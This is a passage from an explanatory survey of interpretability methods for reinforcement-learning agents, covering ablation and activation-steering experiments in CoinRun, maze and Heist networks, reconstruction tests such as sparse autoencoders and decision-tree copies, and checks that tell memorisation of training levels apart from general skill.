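| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
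| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Failures at buzzsaws became about 34 times as common, while failures at enemies did not increase. The direction therefore carries information about buzzsaws that the agent uses to avoid them, since an edit that simply damaged the network should have made the agent worse at everything. The other edit was slightly less selective, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

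In the last row, the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, and the unedited agent failed at them in 32.20% of levels. The edit had raised the failure rate only from 0.37% to 12.76%, about 39% of the increase that invisibility caused, so the network must have other ways to detect a buzzsaw. Repeating the procedure raised that share to about 50% before other abilities began to suffer. Without the test on invisible buzzsaws, the researchers could easily have concluded that the edit made the agent completely blind to them.

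### The cheese channels of a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used similar methods to study goals. They examined one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse agents, a network with 15 convolutional layers. It had trained in mazes with the cheese placed at random within the 5 by 5 squares nearest the top right corner.

The researchers ran it in 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting that it would do so is right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model with three distances as inputs was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, few steps from the fork,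 or close to the fork in a straight line.

The straight-line distance is the unexpected factor, because a mouse that only minimized steps would ignore it. Mini and colleagues take its influence as a sign that the mouse pursues cheese when it sees it nearby. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Dropping the straight-line distance lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7%, and in several of the other mice, which were trained with different cheese regions, the distance had no effect or the opposite effect. Dropping the distance between cheese and corner has a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 75.9%.

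Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. A commenter on the group's earlier forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), wrote that going to the corner region would not have earned full reward in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese there. A policy that heads for the region but turns aside for cheese when it is close enough would have done well in training and would produce roughly the mixture seen in the tests. This policy could be described as having two goals or as following one rule with two parts, and the difference seems to be largely one of wording.

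#### Swapping activations

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds to positions in the maze. The researchers looked through these channels and picked out eleven whose positive activations moved when the cheese moved.

If these channels record only where the cheese is, then replacing their activations with those from a different maze should not change the mouse's behavior as long as the cheese is in the same place. If the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze, the mouse should act as if the cheese had moved. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

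The 11% means that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position. A comparison with eleven other channels, chosen at random, points the same way. Here the figures are the average change in the action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
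| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese makes a clear difference only for the cheese channels. But swapping these channels changes behaviour more than swapping random ones even when the cheese hasn't moved, which the simple account doesn't predict. Mini and colleagues say the figures are somewhat weaker than they would expect if that account were entirely accurate, and suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the actions.

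#### Steering by one activation

In one experiment, the researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768. They set one position in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand, and the mouse often ignored the cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze.

To measure this over many mazes, they removed the cheese, chose each free square in turn as the target, and took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path:

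(π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps. This makes long and short paths comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a single deviation about 1.3% of the time, so the figures describe a strong pull and not reliable control. Steering worked worst for targets far from the route to the top right corner. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, which suggests that the network has further mechanisms for finding cheese outside the eleven channels.

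In another experiment, the researchers recorded the whole layer's activations at the start of a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it throughout the maze made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding it had no effect. The forum post also describes a control in which the researchers added random numbers of about the same size instead. This made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, whereas it could still find its way around after the cheese vector was subtracted.

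### A goal or a belief?

The forum post described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. One commenter asked why it shouldn't be considered simply a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's record of the cheese's position, not its desire for cheese.

Members of the team replied that a motivation has to consist of simple operations somewhere, and that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a target that normally tracks the cheese. By that definition, channel 55 is part of the motivation. They also reported that different cheese channels seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions, which wouldn't be explained if the channels only recorded its position. The commenter was concerned about control. In an agent that makes complicated plans, changing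 a goal might direct the agent more dependably than changing a belief, which may have consequences that are hard to foresee.

The experiments fit the word "belief" at least as well. When the researchers swapped in activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the mouse tended to ignore the imaginary cheese, just as it often ignores real cheese there. So the later layers still determine whether the mouse goes to the place that the channels mark. The cheese vector also seems to be related to perception. It works in another maze only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, and subtracting it often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector does nothing, which would make sense if the mouse can already detect the cheese perfectly well.

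In this maze it is hard to tell whether an edit changes the mouse's belief about the cheese's position or its goal, because the mouse uses the cheese's position only to go there. A better test would be to train a mouse in mazes where cheese brings a reward if the floor is white and a penalty if it is black. An edit to the mouse's belief about position should then attract it on white floors and repel it on black ones, while an edit to its goal should attract it on both.

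#### Several targets

The Heist thesis followed up the maze work by studying how a network chooses among several targets. It tested the agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with the three keys and the gem in different arms. Without intervention, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials, as it had to in training. When the experimenter added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent went to the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of trials.

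The thesis suggests that such a crude change works because this layer marks places the agent still has to visit with strongly negative values, which rise towards zero as it collects the keys. In one episode, the average of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key has gone. The thesis notes that this doesn't explain why subtracting a constant leads the agent to the red key.

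A more precise experiment set the activations to zero in some arms of the maze but not in others. The agent then always went to an unedited arm, no matter which objects lay in the edited ones. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. Again it's unclear whether to say that the agent no longer wanted the object in an edited arm or no longer detected anything there worth visiting.

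### What an ablation cannot show

If an agent plays as well as before after a researcher removes a feature, the network may not use that feature, or it may have another that does the same job. For example, suppose a network has two buzzsaw detectors, a and b, each equal to 1 when a buzzsaw is ahead and 0 otherwise, and the agent jumps whenever a + b is more than 0.5. If either detector is removed, the sum is still 1 when a buzzsaw is ahead, so the agent still jumps. Someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the agent would hit every buzzsaw if both were removed.

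Trained networks contain this kind of redundancy. The CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws without its main detector. In the maze network, setting all of channel 55 to zero only subtly weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese, according to the forum post. Yet a single large value in that channel could send the mouse across the maze.

Removing features in groups would help, but there are too many groups to try them all. A layer with 128 channels has 8,128 pairs, and about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ sets of eleven. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as a probe or the visible movement of the cheese channels, to suggest which channels belong together. They also need to test in situations where the feature would be useful. Removing a buzzsaw detector does nothing in a level without buzzsaws, and an average over mostly easy levels can hide a large effect in a few hard ones.

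A drop in performance after an edit is also hard to interpret. Later layers have learned to work with the activations that normally reach them, and an edit can produce combinations that never occurred in training. The agent may then fail because those layers receive unfamiliar input, regardless of what the edited part normally represents. For example, meaningless random numbers ruined the mouse's navigation.

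Even setting activations to zero can give the rest of the network false information. In the Heist network, a value near zero seems to mean that nothing is left to do in that part of the maze, so zeroing a channel signals this whether or not it is true. The thesis also redirected the agent by changing the activation at a single position in a single channel, but most of those edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The thesis therefore treats these edits as weaker evidence than the experiments with zero, which is within the normal range.

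Swapping in activations from another maze avoids extreme values, because each one occurred in a real game. The difference between 40% and 11% in the maze network is therefore better evidence of what the cheese channels represent than the more striking result of steering with one activation. A swap can still create an odd combination, since eleven channels may mark the cheese at the bottom left while the rest of the network has detected it at the top right.

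Edits are most informative when they have a specific effect that someone predicted. If an edited agent hits buzzsaws but still dodges enemies, the edit is unlikely to have caused general damage. Similarly, an agent with a broken network would seldom walk straight to a square that the researcher had chosen. Researchers still need to compare successful edits with random edits of the same size, which sometimes redirected the Sokoban agent too.

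## What reconstruction tests show

A reconstruction test keeps only a proposed set of a network's parts, whereas an ablation removes one part. Researchers use reconstruction tests to rebuild the observation from the activations, the activations from a few named features, or the policy from less than the original network had, and success means something different in each case.

### Rebuilding the observation

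To rebuild the observation, a researcher freezes the trained network and trains a second network, called a decoder, to turn its activations back into the image. The usual measure is the mean squared error,

error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, x̂ᵢ is the decoder's estimate and n is the number of pixels.

This average can hide the loss of a small object. Atari agents often receive images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 pixels in total. If the ball covers four of them, a decoder that leaves out the ball can still get 99.94% of the pixels right. Researchers can avoid this by reconstructing the game state instead, such as the coordinates of the ball and paddles, and measuring the error for each object.

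An accurate reconstruction may reveal little about what a network has learned, because even an untrained convolutional network preserves much of the image. Decoders, like probes, therefore need to be compared with ones trained on a network with random weights. A decoder also learns how objects are usually arranged, so it can draw details that the activations don't record. For example, if a Pong network's activations record the height of the opponent's paddle but not the height of the ball, the decoder can learn to draw the ball level with the paddle, since the two heights are usually similar. The network will then appear to track the ball. A researcher can detect this by decoding the activations for images in which the opponent stands still while the ball moves.

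A failed reconstruction is also ambiguous, because a good policy can discard whatever doesn't affect its reward. An agent that walks to a coin in a corridor needs the coin's direction, left or right, but not its distance. If its network keeps only the direction, no decoder can recover the distance, yet the agent still collects every coin.

The training objective also affects what a network discards. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks, with the same design except for their output layers, to reach a goal in a branching maze. One learned by DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and the other by PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both solved the maze.

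The researchers then asked which positions in the maze each network represented alike. They measured this by the cosine similarity of the activations,

cos(z₁, z₂) = z₁ · z₂ / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖),

which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. They compared two ways of pairing positions. In a two-by-two grid with the goal at the top right, the top left and bottom right corners are equivalent, because each is one step from the goal and the grid looks the same after a reflection. But the agent must go right from one and up from the other. The two bottom corners are at different distances from the goal, yet "up" is a good move from both.

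The DQN network represented equivalent positions alike, while the PPO network represented positions with the same best action alike. Overlap between the two groups cannot explain PPO's result, since only 5% of pairs with the same best action were also equivalent. To find the cause, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with SARSA, which estimates values as DQN does but learns only from its current play, as PPO does. The SARSA network resembled the DQN network, so the training objective seems to matter more than how the agent collects its experience. The pattern was weaker in Pong, where the researchers could compare only mirror images of the screen.

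A decoder might therefore recover the distance to the goal more easily from the DQN network than from the PPO network, although both agents reach the goal. Halvagal and colleagues did not test this directly. Their results show what each network emphasises, but not what it has lost completely, because a decoder can still distinguish two lists of activations that are very similar.

### Rebuilding the activations

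A researcher who has named some of a network's features can test whether they account for its play. At each step, a program computes the activations of one layer, replaces them with a version rebuilt from the named features alone, and lets the later layers choose the action. The agent has to take the actions chosen this way, because small errors can add up over many steps. If the rebuilt activations give the original action on 99% of steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of 200 original actions in a row is about 13%. Many of the changed actions may do no harm, and the agent's score shows whether they hurt its play.

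A useful measure is the share of the agent's advantage over random play that survives:

retained share = (R_rebuilt − R_random) / (R_full − R_random).

R_full is the unaltered agent's score, R_random is the score of random play, and R_rebuilt is the agent's score with rebuilt activations. If these scores were 110, 10 and 80, the retained share would be (80 − 10) / (110 − 10) = 0.7. If random play scored 60 instead, the retained share would fall to 0.4.

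The error in the activations cannot replace this measure, because a small error can change what the agent does. Suppose a layer has two activations, 10 and 0.1, and the agent turns left when the second is positive and right otherwise. Rebuilding them as 10 and 0 loses only about 0.01% of their total squared size, but the agent turns right instead of left. The test also needs a control with the same number of randomly chosen directions, because an easy game may require very little of what the layer contains.

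#### Sparse autoencoders

The features can come from a sparse autoencoder or from matrix factorisation, which Hilton and colleagues used to find object detectors in a network trained on CoinRun. A layer can represent more features than it has units by using a different mixture of units for each one. This is called superposition. The features then interfere with one another, but this does little harm if few are active at once.

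A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It turns a layer's activations z into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then turns f back into an estimate of z. In a simple version,

f = TopK(E(z − b)) and ẑ = Df + b,

where E and D are tables of learned weights and b is a list of learned constants. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between z and ẑ. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the hope is that a person can recognise what the images that activate it have in common.

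In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie applied this method to a small DQN that averages 2,227 points in Ms. Pacman. The network's last hidden layer has 512 units. The autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which 50 can be active at a time. About 80% of the features never became active in 1,000 test games.

One of the remaining features is active on about 1% of images, when the player is travelling left along the bottom of the screen. It makes the agent more likely to turn upward or keep going, and less likely to turn back. The feature is easy to interpret, but it is specific to one part of the maze, so it is not obviously general.

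Another feature is active when the player is losing its last life. The game ignores the controls at that point, so the feature cannot help the agent choose an action. DuPlessie concludes that the network learned the concept although it brought no benefit in training. That seems too strong, because a DQN also has to estimate future reward, and a feature that indicates the game is over is useful for that.

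These two features may not be typical. If 50 of about 410 features are active on each image, each feature is active on 12% of images on average. DuPlessie considers features that are active on more than 10% of images unlikely to be interpretable, so much of the reconstruction may depend on features that people cannot interpret. DuPlessie also reports no score for an agent that acts on the reconstructed activations, so it is unknown how much of the original score such an agent would keep.

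A follow-up, *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2025), compared 24 DQNs trained on the same game. The autoencoders for the best players had about 400 to 550 live features, and beyond that point, networks whose autoencoders had more live features played worse. DuPlessie suggests that the game may require only about 400 features, that the networks may make little use of superposition and be limited by their 512 units, or that the autoencoders may have failed to generalise. The relationship accounts for only about a third of the variation between networks, so it is weak evidence for a "true" number of features.

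In these small studies, the method found some readable features in game-playing networks but failed to separate the keys in Heist. The studies don't show that those features account for the agents' skill.

### Rebuilding the policy from less

A researcher can also remove part of what a policy uses and try to reproduce its behaviour with the rest. The result is easiest to interpret when the original network still makes the decisions.

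#### Hiding part of the image

Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, kept the original network and hid part of its input. They trained a second network to produce a mask m, which gives each pixel of an image s a weight between 0 and 1. If f is the frozen policy, the mask network minimises

½‖f(m ⊙ s) − f(s)‖² + α‖m‖₁,

where ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its weight. The first term penalises changes to the action, and the second penalises leaving pixels visible. A larger α therefore produces a smaller visible area.

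One of their agents drives a simulated car in Duckietown, a small town with marked roads. The researchers trained it on one map and tested it on that map and nine others. With the mask, it earned more reward than the original agent on nine of the ten maps, so the masked agent is not an exact copy. The original network was apparently reacting to parts of the background in ways that lowered its reward.

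Another possible explanation is that the shape of the mask itself carries information, since the mask network sees the whole image. For example, it could leave the left side brighter whenever the car should turn left. Training the mask network to match the original actions might encourage this. Using a fixed rule to hide everything except the lane markings would be a cleaner test, because the rule could not adapt to signal the correct action.

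#### Pruning the network

Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed weights instead of pixels. After training a network, they deleted the 20% of its weights closest to zero, reset the others to their starting values and trained it again. After many rounds of this, some inputs had lost all their connections to the network.

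In Cart-Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It normally receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Pruning removed both cart variables, and agents trained on only the pole variables still learned the task. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, pruning removed information about enemy bullets more than one step away, because the agent could still dodge a bullet at the last moment.

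These results show how little information is enough for a good score, but not what the original network used, because every pruned network was retrained and may have learned a different rule. The method also has biases. In the simple control tasks, the size of the first layer's starting weights strongly affected which inputs the method removed.

#### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree replaces the network altogether. It asks a series of questions, such as whether the ball is above a certain height, and the answers lead to an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER for training such trees:

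1. The network plays, and a program records the action it takes in each state.
2. The program trains a tree on these examples.
3. The tree plays, and the program records what the network would have done in each state that the tree reaches.
4. The program adds these examples to the others, trains a new tree and repeats the process.

The third step matters because a tree that makes a mistake may reach states that the network would have avoided. In Atari Pong, a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) won every point, like the DQN it copied. A tree with 127 nodes won by 20 points instead of 21, and one with 31 nodes only matched its opponent's score. Most of the skill therefore fits into a fairly small set of rules, though winning the last point takes hundreds more rules.

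A person can't hold a tree this large in mind as an explanation. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can trace the rules behind any single action of a VIPER tree but can't work through a deep tree's computations themselves. Bastani and colleagues, however, mainly wanted policies whose safety a computer could check.

### Matching actions or matching reward

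A copy can agree with the network on nearly every action and still play badly. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example, simplified here. In a corridor, a door nine steps to the left leads to a reward of 30, and the right-hand end has a reward of 29. The network walks left and takes the door. A copy that always goes left differs from the network only at the door, where it walks past and gets nothing. A copy that always goes right differs almost everywhere but earns 29.

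VIPER therefore gives each state s a weight,

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the return the network expects from that state and Q(s, a) is the return it expects after taking action a there. The weight is the cost of the worst possible action. It is large at the door and small where a mistake is easy to correct. To win every point in Pong, a method that counted all disagreements equally needed a tree about ten times as large.

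Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that explanations should match reward instead of actions. Steering slightly more or less to the left may avoid the same collision, so they consider it a mistake to look for the causes of the exact angle. When they trained masks for a Duckietown driver, those that preserved its actions highlighted both white edge lines and the yellow center line, while those that preserved its reward usually highlighted only the right-hand white line.

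They then removed the lines one at a time. Without the yellow line, the agent drove about as well as before. Without the left line it did slightly worse, and without the right line its return fell sharply. The reward-based masks had therefore identified what the agent needed to drive well on that road.

Yang and colleagues also trained an agent on roads without a yellow line. The action-based mask still highlighted the yellow line, and they regard this as proof that matching actions produces irrelevant explanations. But a network that has never seen a yellow line can react to one. If the line slightly changed the steering without affecting the reward, the mask correctly highlighted it.

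Matching actions seems the better starting point for finding out what a network has learned. A network may react to a cue in a way that doesn't lower its reward on the training road but causes an accident elsewhere, and a test that measures only reward on the training road would miss this. Matching reward is better for finding out what the task requires, but it has to cover enough steps. In CoinRun, the reward is zero until the agent reaches the coin, so almost any action matches the next reward. Yang and colleagues offer a version that matches reward over several steps, and with ten steps it highlighted parts of the road further ahead.

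### Copies that agree only in training

A network and its copy can behave alike in training but differently in other situations. VIPER's decision tree for Pong receives the position and velocity of the ball and the movement of its own paddle, but nothing about the opponent's paddle, so it can't use the opponent as a cue even if the DQN does. The tree's perfect score shows that its inputs are enough to win, but it doesn't show that the DQN relies on the ball.

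The following invented scores show how an altered game can help. The network and one copy rely on the opponent's paddle, while the other copy relies on the ball.

| Player | Ordinary game | Retained share | Opponent stands still | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random play | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| Network | 110 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Copy that uses the paddle | 108 | 0.98 | 38 | 0.93 |
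| Copy that uses the ball | 110 | 1 | 105 | 3.17 |

In the ordinary game, the copy that uses the ball looks slightly better. In the altered game, it plays much better than the network, which makes it a worse account of what the network learned, because a faithful copy should fail where the network fails. The share of the network's performance that a copy retains measures skill, not faithfulness, so researchers should also check whether the copy and the network take the same actions, especially when the network makes mistakes.

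A copy can also have faults that the original lacks. Bastani and colleagues trained a decision tree with 31 nodes to copy a network that played a toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent. Both scored the maximum in tests. A program that checks every possible starting position in a given region then found one near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail there. A copy can therefore differ from the original even when the game is unchanged, and a sample of games can miss the difference.

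The same caution applies to pruned networks and masks. One of Vischer and colleagues' agents collects coins in a grid while two enemies patrol fixed stretches of it. Pruning removed the inputs for squares that the enemies never visit. If an enemy left its usual route, the pruned agent could not detect it there, though the original agent might. In Duckietown, the masks usually highlighted the lane markings, but on bends unlike any in training they shifted to the lake and the grass, and the car got stuck. So a mask that looks sensible on the training map doesn't show what the agent will respond to on another map.

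### What the remainder may hide

A retained share of 0.7 leaves 30% of the agent's advantage unexplained. The agent may have become slightly worse in every situation, or it may fail completely in 30% of levels because the reconstruction left out one feature, such as a buzzsaw detector. The average could be the same in both cases, so researchers need separate scores for each kind of level.

A reconstruction with a retained share close to 1 can still leave out an important feature. If a feature matters in one level out of 200, losing it lowers the success rate by at most half a percentage point. A reconstruction of KataGo, for example, could omit the channels responsible for its mistakes about large rings of stones and still play ordinary games at nearly full strength. The features that matter least in training may explain why a network fails on an altered task.

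Researchers can also study the remainder, z − ẑ, which is the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. They can train a probe on it, or swap it between two situations and see whether the agent's action changes. Suppose the named features of a Pong network describe only the ball and the agent's paddle. If swapping the remainder makes the agent follow a different opponent, those features leave out a cue that the network uses.

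## How to tell memorisation from a general rule

Even if a reconstruction keeps an agent's whole score on its training levels, the network may have learned only those levels rather than how to play the game. Memorisation and general skill are easy to confuse in reinforcement learning. Researchers who train image classifiers normally set some images aside for testing, but for years Atari researchers trained and tested agents on the same game. A language model can also do well on questions that were in its training text, but Atari agents had a further advantage because their games ran the same way every time.

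### Scoring without looking at the screen

The original Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that in the standard research software, each game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence of actions and replaying it.

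Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute, which does little except memorise. It builds a tree of everything that has happened in past games, with a branch for each action tried. Since nothing in the games is random, trying an action once at a given point is enough to learn its outcome. The Brute follows the best path found so far and occasionally acts at random to look for a better one. The tree also records the screen images, but they add no information because the earlier actions already determine what is on the screen.

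After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN. In Space Invaders it averaged 1,432, compared with 673. It did badly in other games, such as Freeway, but in an earlier evaluation under different rules it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

The remedy that Machado and colleagues recommend is called sticky actions. If the agent chooses action aₜ at time t, the game executes

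Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς,

where Aₜ₋₁ is the action it executed last. They set ς to 0.25. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. With sticky actions, the Brute's average fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN averaged 3,123 and 687.

DQN therefore doesn't need a deterministic game to reach its usual scores. But the DQNs in this comparison also trained with sticky actions, so the result doesn't show what a DQN learns when nothing is random. Sticky actions are now common, and *Dopamine* (2018), a software package for reinforcement learning research, turns them on by default. In its tests, sticky actions usually lowered scores but didn't change which of two algorithms did better.

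A weaker remedy is to begin each game with a random number of idle moves. The game is still deterministic after those moves, so methods like the Brute still do well, as Machado and colleagues note. In Freeway the idle moves have no effect.

### Agents that know their levels by heart

Sticky actions expose an agent that replays a sequence, but a network can memorise levels in a more flexible way. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained A3C agents in small grid mazes where some objects give a reward and others a penalty. The maximum total reward in a maze is 2.1.

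They also made mazes that contain facts an agent can only memorise. In these training mazes, each object's reward had some chance of being reversed, so that a normally good object became bad. The reversals stayed the same whenever a maze came up again, and the test mazes had none. The table gives the training score and then the test score for convolutional networks in the simplest mazes, averaged over the three best agents.

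| Training mazes | No reversals | 20% reversed | 50% reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

When half the rewards are reversed, no general rule determines which objects are good. The agents still scored 2.0 on 1,000 such mazes, so they must have memorised which objects were good in which maze. Without reversals, all the agents had perfect training scores, but their test scores ranged from −0.1 to 2.1.

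Zhang and colleagues then added sticky actions, random starts or both to the training mazes. Agents that failed on new mazes still scored highly on these. This makes sense if the network recognises the maze instead of counting its steps. When a repeated action moves the agent one square too far, the maze still looks familiar, and the agent can head for the objects it has learned are good. So an agent can pass the test that the Brute failed even if it has memorised the training mazes.

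The experiment also shows that a network's capacity to memorise is a poor guide to whether it will memorise. On 10,000 mazes with half the rewards reversed, a larger convolutional network scored 1.6 and a smaller one scored 1.2, so the larger one could memorise more. But after training on 100 ordinary mazes, the larger network also did better on new ones, scoring 1.4 compared with 1.2. A fully connected network scored only 0.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute the convolutional networks' advantage to applying the same filters everywhere, which suits a game in which an object has the same value wherever it is.

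### When the scoreboard is enough

An agent can memorise its training levels only if something on the screen identifies the level or the agent's progress through it. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found such a cue in Sonic the Hedgehog, a game in which the player runs through a landscape. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving right. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen, so the researchers trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

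Song and colleagues call this kind of failure observational overfitting, because the agent relies on parts of the image that don't affect how the game works. In Sonic, an agent that always runs the level in the same way can use the timer to choose when to jump the third gap.

The experiment shows that the scoreboard is sufficient, but an agent that sees the whole screen might not use it. To test this, the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training. On 11 unseen levels, the average score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the DQN network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with the IMPALA network. The improvement is small but probably real, since the standard deviation between runs was 40. With the scoreboard hidden, the agent can still see other indicators of progress, such as clouds that scroll past as Sonic advances.

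To study the problem in general, Song and colleagues write the agent's observation as

o = h(f(s), g(s)),

where s is the true state of the game, f produces the part of the image that works the same way in every level, g produces a part that differs from level to level, and h combines them. An example with single numbers shows why one level is not enough. Suppose the correct action is 2s, and the agent sees s along with a background quantity that equals 3s in the first level. A linear policy gives s a weight w₁ and the background a weight w₂, so it is correct whenever w₁ + 3w₂ = 2. The weights (2, 0) ignore the background and satisfy this, but so do (½, ½).

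In a second level, where the background equals −s, the policy with weights (½, ½) outputs 0 instead of 2s. Training on both levels adds the condition w₁ − w₂ = 2, and only (2, 0) satisfies both conditions. Real images contain far more irrelevant quantities, so ruling them all out takes more levels. In Song and colleagues' linear experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant quantities.

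Guillet, Wilson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with neural networks in *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their agents balance a pendulum and receive 30 numbers, of which only three are the true state. Ten others are mixtures of those three that change from level to level. Agents trained on one level used both the true state and the mixtures. The researchers then trained a single student network to imitate the agents from 12 levels, and the student relied only on the true state. Imitating four agents was enough to remove most of the dependence on irrelevant numbers, but the student needed more agents to play new levels well, so using the right inputs was not sufficient for a good general policy.

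### What each check rules out

Several checks can help distinguish these ways of succeeding, but most can't distinguish all of them. The table shows the expected result of each check for three idealised agents.

| Check | Replays one action sequence | Recognises the level and recalls its solution | Applies a general rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sticky actions | Fails | Usually passes | Usually passes |
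| Random start in a training level | Fails | Often passes | Passes |
| Images swapped for those of another level | Plays as before | Fails | Fails |
| New level | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Swapping the images means showing the agent a recording of another level while its actions take effect in the level it is playing. This is a better test than a black screen, because the network has never seen a black screen and may fail for that reason alone. If the agent's score does not drop after the swap, it is not reacting to what is on the screen. If the score drops sharply, the agent evidently uses the images, but it could be using them either to recognise the level or to apply a general rule.

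A related check is to train another agent whose only input is a clock, the number of steps since the start. If this agent matches the main agent's score, that score is no evidence that the main agent uses the screen. In the corridor where the coin is always five steps to the right, a clock is all an agent needs. Like the scoreboard experiment in Sonic, this check shows what the training levels allow, and researchers still have to test what the main agent does. They can run the check before training the main agent, and then add sticky actions or more levels if the clock turns out to be enough.

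Testing on new levels is the only check in the table that distinguishes an agent that recalls solutions from one that applies a rule. Researchers have therefore looked for a sign of memorisation inside the network.

### Level identity in the activations

An agent that recalls a level's solution has to recognise the level, so its activations must carry information about which level it is playing. Garcin and colleagues measure this information as I(Z; L). They give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. An overfitted agent might learn that three objects on the line mean level 1, and that in level 1 it should reject the triangle. This works in training but fails when a new level also has three objects.

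Garcin and colleagues show that I(Z; L) often cannot be zero, even for a network that has learned a general rule. Suppose 10% of the parts are defective in one level and 50% in another, and the agent's only feature is whether the current part is defective. The agent cannot memorise anything, but it finds defects more often in the second level, so the feature's value helps to predict the level. If the levels are equally common, I(Z; L) is about 0.15 bits, out of a possible 1.

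The measure also fails to rank agents by how well they play. In Garcin and colleagues' Procgen experiments, the policy features of a PPO agent with separate networks retained about 52% of the level-specific information available in the images. For PPG, a variant that periodically trains the policy network to predict values, the figure was about 76%, although PPG performed better. A large amount of level-specific information is therefore a reason to suspect memorisation, but does not prove it.

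The policy may not use this information, and an intervention could help to test whether it does. A researcher could find and remove the directions in the activations that identify the level. If the agent recalls solutions, its score on training levels should then fall towards its score on new levels, which should hardly change. If both scores fall, the edit has probably damaged something the agent needs on all levels.

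### When memorising earns more reward

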